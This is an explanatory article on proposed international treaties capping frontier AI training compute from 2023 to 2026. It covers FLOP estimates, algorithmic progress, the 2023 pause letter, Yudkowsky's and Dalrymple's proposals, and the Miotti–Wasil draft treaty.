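# Published treaty proposals for international caps on frontier AI training compute, 2023–2026

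## What a cap on training compute would limit

A compute cap prohibits training an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have published drafts of international agreements that would impose one, mostly because they fear that companies will build AI systems nobody can control. None is in force.

The drafts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. 10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros, ten times as much as 10²⁵.

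### How a model learns

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, plus fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters are useless until the model is trained. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

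Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training on a huge, general body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model on narrower material. Developers show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but every answer requires further operations. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but the total for a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

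A cap on training compute would not limit inference, and this omission matters more now than it did in 2023. Until recently, most gains came from larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each answer.

Larger runs give better models for a reason that researchers can write down, at least in part. They measure a model's prediction error as its "loss", and they have found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this version of the rule, known as a scaling law:

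L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

A model's loss falls towards a floor as developers add parameters and training text, which is counted in word-pieces called tokens. Researchers estimate the floor and the rate of decline by fitting constants to experiments. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer who wants a lower loss needs more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites a count showing that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

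Models usually become more capable as their loss falls, but unevenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, then jumped well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of tests that give no credit for near misses. This makes little difference to a regulator, because a model that solves a problem poses different risks from one that nearly solves it.

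### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows the hardware can work out the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, while total FLOP is the number of operations performed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves during training, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% and the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

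Take Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, put its capacity in May 2026 at 760,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of any data centre at the time. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose the whole site trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

- 760,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at full speed
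- × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in practice
- × 7.8 million seconds = 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At that rate the site would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours and 10²⁶ in under four days. Utilisation is the least certain input. At 20% the 90-day total falls to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 60% it rises to 3.5 × 10²⁷. A company would also rarely use a whole site for a single run, but the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time needed to reach these thresholds keeps falling.

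The 6 × N × D rule gives a second estimate of the same total, so each method can be used to check the other. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Erben and colleagues estimate that its pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need 67 days at 40% utilisation, a plausible length for such a run. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Under a cap, these estimates could therefore distinguish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from one of 10²⁶, but they could not settle a dispute over a few per cent.

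People disagree more about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later that was harder to defend, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer then discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. This last exclusion matters a lot for a treaty, because strong models already exist and could serve as parents to models whose own training stays under the cap.

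### Why the drafts regulate compute

The drafts cap training compute, although the concern behind them is what models can do. A direct limit on capability would be hard to apply in time, because a developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and nobody can reliably forecast them beforehand. Even tests on finished models are poor guides to behaviour in real use. If the danger begins when the model exists, a rule that takes effect after testing comes too late.

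A company has to estimate the compute for a training run before it begins anyway, because it must reserve the chips and the money. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers also can't easily get around a cap by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same method produces a weaker model.

Large runs are also expensive, which keeps the number of developers to watch small. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Buying the hardware costs far more. An H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022, so 100,000 of them would have cost $3.4 billion.

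TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the specialised memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching the circuits. Inspectors could begin with the sales records of a handful of firms, but those records would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls.

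Compute is convenient to cap for these reasons, but it is an imprecise measure of danger, as critics of the drafts emphasize. Compute is only loosely related to a model's loss, as is loss to capability and capability to risk.

### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed cap

Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. It weakens a cap on training compute, so every draft has to deal with it.

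Ho and colleagues produced the standard historical estimate by fitting the scaling law above, with an added term for time, to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to fourteen months), which is close to a threefold fall each year.

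If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a run exactly at the cap will achieve after one year what would have taken 3 times the cap with the original methods, after two years 9 times, and after four years 81 times. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap at the same pace, from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ over those four years. The four-year multiple ranges from about 11 to about 780 across the confidence interval.

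A fixed cap would still slow AI progress a great deal. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, or about 20,700-fold over four years. With compute capped, better methods alone would give an 81-fold gain over the same period, so at these rates a fixed cap would delay progress but not stop it.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has published one of the draft treaties, tracks the cheapest model to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the cost fell 16- to 60-fold a year,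 including gains from post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, also includes post-training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Worth of a run at a fixed cap after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 81× |
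| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | about 3× | 81× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute | about 10× | 10,000× |
| MIRI | All training compute, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 65,000× to 13 million× |

The figures at the bottom of the last column are not reliable forecasts. MIRI's data span about two years, and its own prediction, around 20× with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, reaches only one year ahead. Ho is openly critical of the whole literature, including his own paper, and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

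A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The study's total gain for large runs is about 3,360×, compared with 22,000× from a simple extrapolation of Ho and colleagues' work. In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress could amount to as little as 20×. If many improvements help only in bigger runs, developers under a cap will benefit from fewer of them. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³. Ho also notes that capabilities rose during the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data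 is the likelier cause.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems may take over much of the research that produces these gains, which would speed them up. It concludes that the amount of hardware inspectors monitor must grow every year or start out large.

### Caps, licences and reports

The drafts attach different consequences to exceeding their compute thresholds. A cap bans training above it. A licensing threshold requires a developer to get permission, which a regulator can refuse or grant with conditions. A reporting threshold requires the developer to notify the authorities and may bring other duties, but the developer doesn't need permission. One agreement can use all three, with reporting at the lowest threshold and the ban at the highest.

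Existing law has set compute thresholds for reporting and other duties, but it has not capped training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. It can also order a model off the market, but developers don't need a licence to begin training.

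Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. They also argue that stricter rules should have higher thresholds. A cap uses the same rough measure to prohibit training above a set limit, a much more serious consequence.

Some rules apply to FLOP/s instead of total FLOP. The American order, for example, also had a reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain speed. A limit on speed restricts the number and power of the chips, but a developer can compensate by training for longer, since a tenth of the chips will do the same work in ten times as many days.

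### The nuclear precedent

The structure of most of the drafts is based on nuclear weapons control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons, all other parties renounced them, and every party agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the parties without nuclear weapons to check that they are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use.

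## The calls of 2023: from a six-month pause to a global ceiling

The earliest of these proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter that fell far short of proposing a treaty. In the letter, dated 22 March, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI company to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If companies couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

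Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The institute's staff had written the letter with advice from the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Companies and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute's April brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), recommended regulating access to computing power, but through national agencies. The letter came closest to a compute cap when it quoted OpenAI's view that leading developers might one day need to agree to limit the growth of training compute, to which the institute responded that the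 time had come.

The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) called training compute a good proxy for power and suggested that the pause could apply above some threshold, without choosing one. It also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different rule, because better methods can produce a more powerful model that is no larger. Epoch AI later estimated that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4 with a similar amount, so a threshold based on GPT-4 would have been about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

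The letter also left open who would verify the pause and what would end it. That September, David Manheim (2023) complained in *What's in a Pause?* that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium that had no details.

Other critics said the letter fed hype about AI or distracted from present harms such as discrimination. The institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that it was also working on present harms. Some argued that a pause would hurt safety research, because researchers had little but theory and toy experiments to work with before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. This objection is weak against the letter, which would have left GPT-4 and everything below it available for study, but stronger against a pause of many years.

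The institute had more trouble answering the concern that other countries would catch up during a pause. It replied that six months was too short for that, but admitted that the safety work would take longer. A pause long enough to finish the work might therefore let rivals catch up, unless they paused too.

### Yudkowsky's ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, signed it. Yudkowsky explained why in TIME on 29 March 2023. He considered a six-month pause better than nothing, but he expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth will die, a case he and Soares made at book length in 2025. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half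 as long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the closure of all large clusters of AI chips. Governments would set a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exemption for governments or militaries, and lower it over the years to offset better algorithms. He considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

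Governments would also track every AI chip sold and make agreements to stop training runs from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

A single government could carry out part of this list without a treaty:

| Demand | What one state can do alone | What needs an agreement |
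|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Enforce it at home | Stopping developers from moving abroad |
| Lowering the ceiling | Cut its own limit | A procedure for making the same cuts everywhere |
| No military exemption | Restrain its own forces | Evidence that rival forces have stopped too |
| Tracking chips | Watch its own firms' sales and exports | Records from the other countries that make, buy and resell chips |
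| Force against violators | Strike, if it is strong enough | A joint commitment to act |

The military rule depends most on a treaty, since few governments would give up large models for their own forces without proof that their rivals had done the same. The use of force is harder to write into a treaty. Yudkowsky conceded, in notes he added on 31 March, that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for striking a state that had not signed. Critics pointed out that no treaty had authorised that attack, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the case is poor evidence about what would follow an attack on Russia or China.

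Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional ones, and that the allies should go ahead even if the other state threatened nuclear retaliation. He also said they should announce this well in advance, since he believes both world wars started because it was unclear what states would fight over. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later essay, makes a similar distinction between lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, and individual violence.

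Critics answered that a threat against a nuclear power could raise the risk of war without stopping the data centre. If the other state doubts the threat and builds anyway, the allies must either back down or bomb the site. Supporters expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought smaller countries would usually give in once the major powers had agreed.

The two sides also disagreed about how likely extinction was. Yudkowsky thinks it is the obvious outcome without a ban, whereas one critic, who put the chance below 20%, called the plan insane. But even a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh a small added risk of nuclear war if the ban worked, so the critics' case depends more on whether the threats would work and how much danger they would add. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

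### Two thresholds that move

In July 2023 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", posted *Compute Thresholds*, a set of rules that read much more like parts of a treaty, on the forum LessWrong. The rules address accidents during training, which Dalrymple compares to laboratory leaks. Testing the finished model would come too late to prevent such an accident, so his checks take place during the training run.

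Above a lower limit, the "Frontier threshold", a developer can train only under the supervision of inspectors from a state or an international body. The inspectors test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute so that the developer can't cut back the tests when chips are scarce. Inspectors should know frontier AI well but have no past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect. They can pause a run whenever the model looks too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the company can appeal.

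Above the higher "Horizon threshold", the default is a ban. A developer can get an exemption only if a supermajority of an expert board is convinced that its safety measures are adequate and every party to the rules agrees. Models below the Frontier threshold can still be misused, but Dalrymple thinks evaluators can safely wait until training ends to assess them, as long as nobody has yet connected the models' outputs to people or vulnerable computer systems.

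Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule. Dalrymple wanted to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow the end of a pause, when developers would be free to use all the chips and methods accumulated during it. He didn't propose a rate. Doubling the thresholds every year would require raising them about 0.19% a day.

When someone discovers a way to get more out of each operation, an international board of experts can lower the thresholds by a rapid vote. If a new method halves the compute needed for some capability, the board can halve the thresholds to offset the gain. This only works if the board hears about the discovery, and companies often keep such methods secret. If methods improved threefold each year without the board knowing, and the thresholds doubled each year, the effective limit would grow sixfold a year.

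Yudkowsky's ceiling could only be lowered. He wanted to stop capabilities from advancing until somebody knew how to make a superhuman system safe, whereas Dalrymple would let them advance slowly under inspection.

Dalrymple's way of counting compute is also unusually strict. A run's total covers all computation in its history back to September 2021, including the training of any model it builds on and any model that may have generated its data. Suppose the Horizon threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then fine-tunes it with another 10²⁵ on the outputs of a stronger model that took 5 × 10²⁵ to train. Ignoring the small amount of compute used to produce those outputs, Dalrymple's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, over the limit. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the parent model in distillation, so their total would be 7 × 10²⁵.

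This closes the distillation loophole, but the accounting could be very difficult. Chatbots have written a lot of the text now on the web, and on a strict reading, a developer who trains on that text must add the chatbots' training compute to its own total. Under Dalrymple's "safe harbor," developers can skip this accounting only if they start from random parameters or data that provably existed before September 2021.

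He also weights operations by their numerical precision. Chips can do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, but each of these less precise operations may contribute less to training. He suggested counting a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 of a "standard FLOP", an 8-bit one as 1 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, and wanted experiments to inform the final values. With these weights, the choice of number format could change a run's total by a factor of up to 1.9.

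Dalrymple gave no FLOP figure for either threshold, and neither the letter nor the TIME article had included one. He also left licensing, chip tracking and verification for later work. The campaign group PauseAI and others soon tried to turn these ideas into international agreements. One such proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), combined a global compute cap with a multinational research consortium called MAGIC.

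### What developers did

No leading developer paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter, and in February 2025 its Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates. The group of companies the letter addressed also grew. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and more than 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025.

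Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any run in its published findings. That is roughly 30 times the compute used for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports fivefold annual growth since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total. Companies seldom disclose these numbers, so there may have been larger runs since.

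The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about seven and a half hours.

Training compute has not grown steadily, though. OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training, and many took considerably less.

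backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶. Still, a ceiling fixed at 10²⁶ in 2023 would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models, unless it had also kept Anthropic from finding the methods behind them. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's and Dalrymple's view that a ceiling has to come down as methods improve.

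Companies have recently returned to the idea of slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but warned that a limit on pre-training loss would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

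Nesov also noted that Anthropic had delayed a pre-training run until January 2027. The delay is closer to what the 2023 letter asked for than anything developers did at the time, but it is voluntary and covers one company. In November an independent monitoring group estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

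## The first treaty text: the global compute cap of November 2023

Yudkowsky and Dalrymple had described rules for governments to adopt, but neither had written them as a treaty. Miotti and Wasil (2023) published a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* on 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Andrea Miotti worked for the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil was an independent researcher. They thought there had been plenty of interest in international rules but few attempts to draft any. Their "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" has 14 short articles.

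### The ban and its definitions

Article II sets the cap by requiring each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. As Yudkowsky wanted, the ban applies to military systems as well as civilian ones. The treaty also sets a lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow appropriate regulations, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Each government writes its own regulations, and Article XI leaves it free to regulate smaller models too or to use other criteria, such as test scores.

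The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the audit threshold of 10²¹ FLOP are both low. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the cap after about 2.4 trillion tokens. GPT-4's training had already used roughly 20 times the cap. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, renting the chips would cost about $700,000 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about $700 for one of 10²¹. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would reach 10²¹ FLOP in a month. At these thresholds, a university department could break the cap and a student could need an audit, whereas supporters of compute rules usually argue that only a few rich companies need watching.

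Article I defines "advanced hardware" broadly, as powerful chips that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. One H100 can do that in a month, and slower chips can do it in a few more months, so the definition could include many gaming computers. Parties must report "large concentrations" of such hardware, but no article defines "large".

Miotti and Wasil also define FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the treaty has no rule for converting between them. Dalrymple's weights for different number formats, published that July, would have provided one. Under a literal reading, 16-bit and 8-bit operations don't count, and a company could go far past 10²⁴ without breaking the cap. The thresholds also refer to the compute "required to develop" a system, without specifying whether that includes compute used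 for a parent model, synthetic data or failed experiments.

Article II also requires parties to prohibit human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The treaty uses "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably for AI that achieves human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks and isn't confined to one field. ASI exceeds human performance in most or all domains.

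This is a sensible backstop, because a compute cap can't prevent someone from training a dangerous model below it. But there is no test for any of these terms and nobody to apply one. In *Taking control*, a policy paper published the month before, Miotti and Wasil wrote that AI systems already matched or beat people on a variety of intellectual tasks, and cited GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam. By their own definition, a government could have argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and would be illegal under the treaty.

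### Who can change the numbers

Miotti and Wasil expected both thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms and new prompting techniques would make smaller runs more dangerous. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva to review the cap one year after the treaty takes effect and at least once a year after that.

The conference can review the cap, but the draft has no voting rule and no procedure for amendments. Article VI gives the power to adjust the thresholds to an international agency, which the parties have yet to create. Until the agency exists, any change would presumably need every party's consent. At the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the parties would have to agree to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10²³ at their first review to keep its effect constant.

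The agency could also lift the cap if it acquired "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and ASI could be built and deployed safely. Since the same agency would do the research on controlling these systems, it would be assessing its own work.

### Emergencies, reports and inspections

Article IV requires every party to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan. Governments would have to be able to stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap, and to withdraw access to a dangerous model. Miotti and Wasil call this a "kill switch" in *Taking control*, where they suggest a drill every few months. In one example, officials would phone OpenAI and have it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

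A drill like that makes sense for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it would do nothing about an open-weight model, because people already have copies. Stopping a run in time has also become much harder. A training run using all of a data centre the size of Meta's Prometheus at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour, so officials would need to know about the run before it began.

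Under Article V, the parties tell "relevant international authorities" how much advanced hardware they have and where it is. They agree that the procedure must allow others to verify these reports and detect secret sites. They also recognise that a protocol for independent evaluators is needed and promise to negotiate one in good faith, but they don't agree to admit inspectors. Article VI has a similar promise to negotiate about the agency, so the ban could be in force for years before anybody had the right to check compliance.

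Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders and requires governments to report dangerous projects, newly discovered capabilities and suspected breaches. Civilian developers must share the same kinds of information through a separate channel. Governments must also protect whistleblowers who report to the state where the work is taking place or to a trusted international body. This would protect an engineer who reported a company for breaking the rules, but if the government itself ran a secret project, the engineer could safely report it only to the international body, which might not exist.

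The draft does little to deter violations. A party must report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers, each have a veto. Article XII lets parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

### What came from the nuclear treaties

Miotti and Wasil credit three models: the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Several of their clauses closely follow the wording of the NPT. Their treaty's title and most of its closing articles match the 2017 *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, which bans the weapons for every party, but they do not credit it.

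| Clause in the AI draft | Where it comes from | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, on averting catastrophe | NPT preamble | An AI disaster replaces nuclear war |
| Article VI, verification agency | NPT Article III | Parties negotiate to create an agency, where the NPT has them accept inspection by the IAEA |
| Article VII, sharing benefits | NPT Article V | Safe AI replaces peaceful nuclear explosions |
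| Article IX, arms race | NPT Article VI | No duty to disarm, but parties must also negotiate to prevent future races |
| Article X, review conferences | NPT Article VIII | At least yearly, where the NPT has five-year intervals |
| Article XI, national rules | NPT Article VII | Protects national AI regulation instead of regional nuclear-free zones |
| Article XII, disputes | 2017 treaty, Article 11 | Leaves out the role of the parties' joint meeting |
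| Article XIII, withdrawal | NPT Article X and 2017 treaty, Article 17 | Takes six months, against three in the NPT and twelve in the 2017 treaty |

The table makes the draft look more like the NPT than it is. Miotti and Wasil's draft has no privileged group like the NPT's five nuclear powers, and in this it follows the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That is fairer, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, and the countries with the strongest AI companies would have the same reason to stay out of this one.

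The draft treaty would be easy to bring into force, because it takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. The United States and China could bring the draft into force by themselves, but so could two countries with no AI industry, in which case it would change almost nothing.

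Miotti and Wasil left out some important provisions of the nuclear treaties they copied from. The NPT required states without nuclear weapons to begin negotiating safeguards agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. The AI draft sets no deadline for its agency or its inspection protocol. The NPT also restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment that aren't under safeguards. The draft has no equivalent rule for AI chips, although Miotti and Wasil argued for export controls against states that refuse to join. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires parties to pass criminal penalties, while the AI draft requires only "appropriate measures" and lets each government decide what those are.

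The 2017 treaty has an article on existing weapons, which requires a party that owns any to take them out of operation immediately, submit a destruction plan within 60 days, and let an international authority verify the work. The AI draft bans possession of any system above the cap, so GPT-4 would become illegal as soon as the United States was bound. But the draft has no rule on whether OpenAI must delete the model, by what date, or how anyone would check that no copy was left. Everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model above the cap would also possess a banned system.

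### The case in *Taking control*

Miotti and Wasil wrote *Taking control* for the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park. They argue that the risk of extinction comes mainly from "scaling", by which they mean building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most useful AI, such as cancer detection, doesn't depend on scaling, so they think governments would give up little by stopping it.

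Miotti and Wasil argue mainly against a competing idea, the responsible scaling policy, which is a company's voluntary promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and manage the risks it finds. Anthropic had just published one. They object that such a policy lets a company continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, whereas companies in other hazardous industries must show beforehand that their work is safe. The company also assesses itself, and may drop its promise if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. They add that the tests do not cover every dangerous ability, and that nobody has a reliable way to remove the problems they do detect.

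A company that wanted to train above the danger threshold would have to convince a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Miotti and Wasil take the idea from nuclear safety, where a reactor's operator has to keep the added risk to nearby residents below a stated figure. They say a company might offer evidence that, for example, it can follow how its model reaches conclusions, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But they admit that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe.

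If so, a regulator who applied the standard strictly would have to refuse everyone, and the danger threshold would become a second, lower cap. *Taking control* doesn't give a figure for this threshold. If it were set at the treaty's 10²¹ FLOP, governments would in effect be banning runs that cost a few hundred dollars. The treaty avoids this because it requires only that developers follow appropriate regulations, a much weaker standard than the policy paper argues for.

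The only firm limit in *Taking control* is the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti and Wasil describe as around the size of ChatGPT. They support it with a 1998 forecast that hardware would match the brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's exam results, and predictions from people at the leading companies, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who gave even odds of AGI by 2028. This evidence is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵.

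They also thought that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to cause extinction, so a cap at one-twentieth of GPT-4's training compute makes most sense as a safety margin against better methods. If methods improved threefold each year, developers would use up that margin in about two years and nine months.

Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country, preferably the United States or Britain, to start by capping training compute at home and building its own kill switch. It would then draft the treaty and present it at another summit six months after the one at Bletchley Park. Under their plan, most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Bletchley Park, but none has signed.

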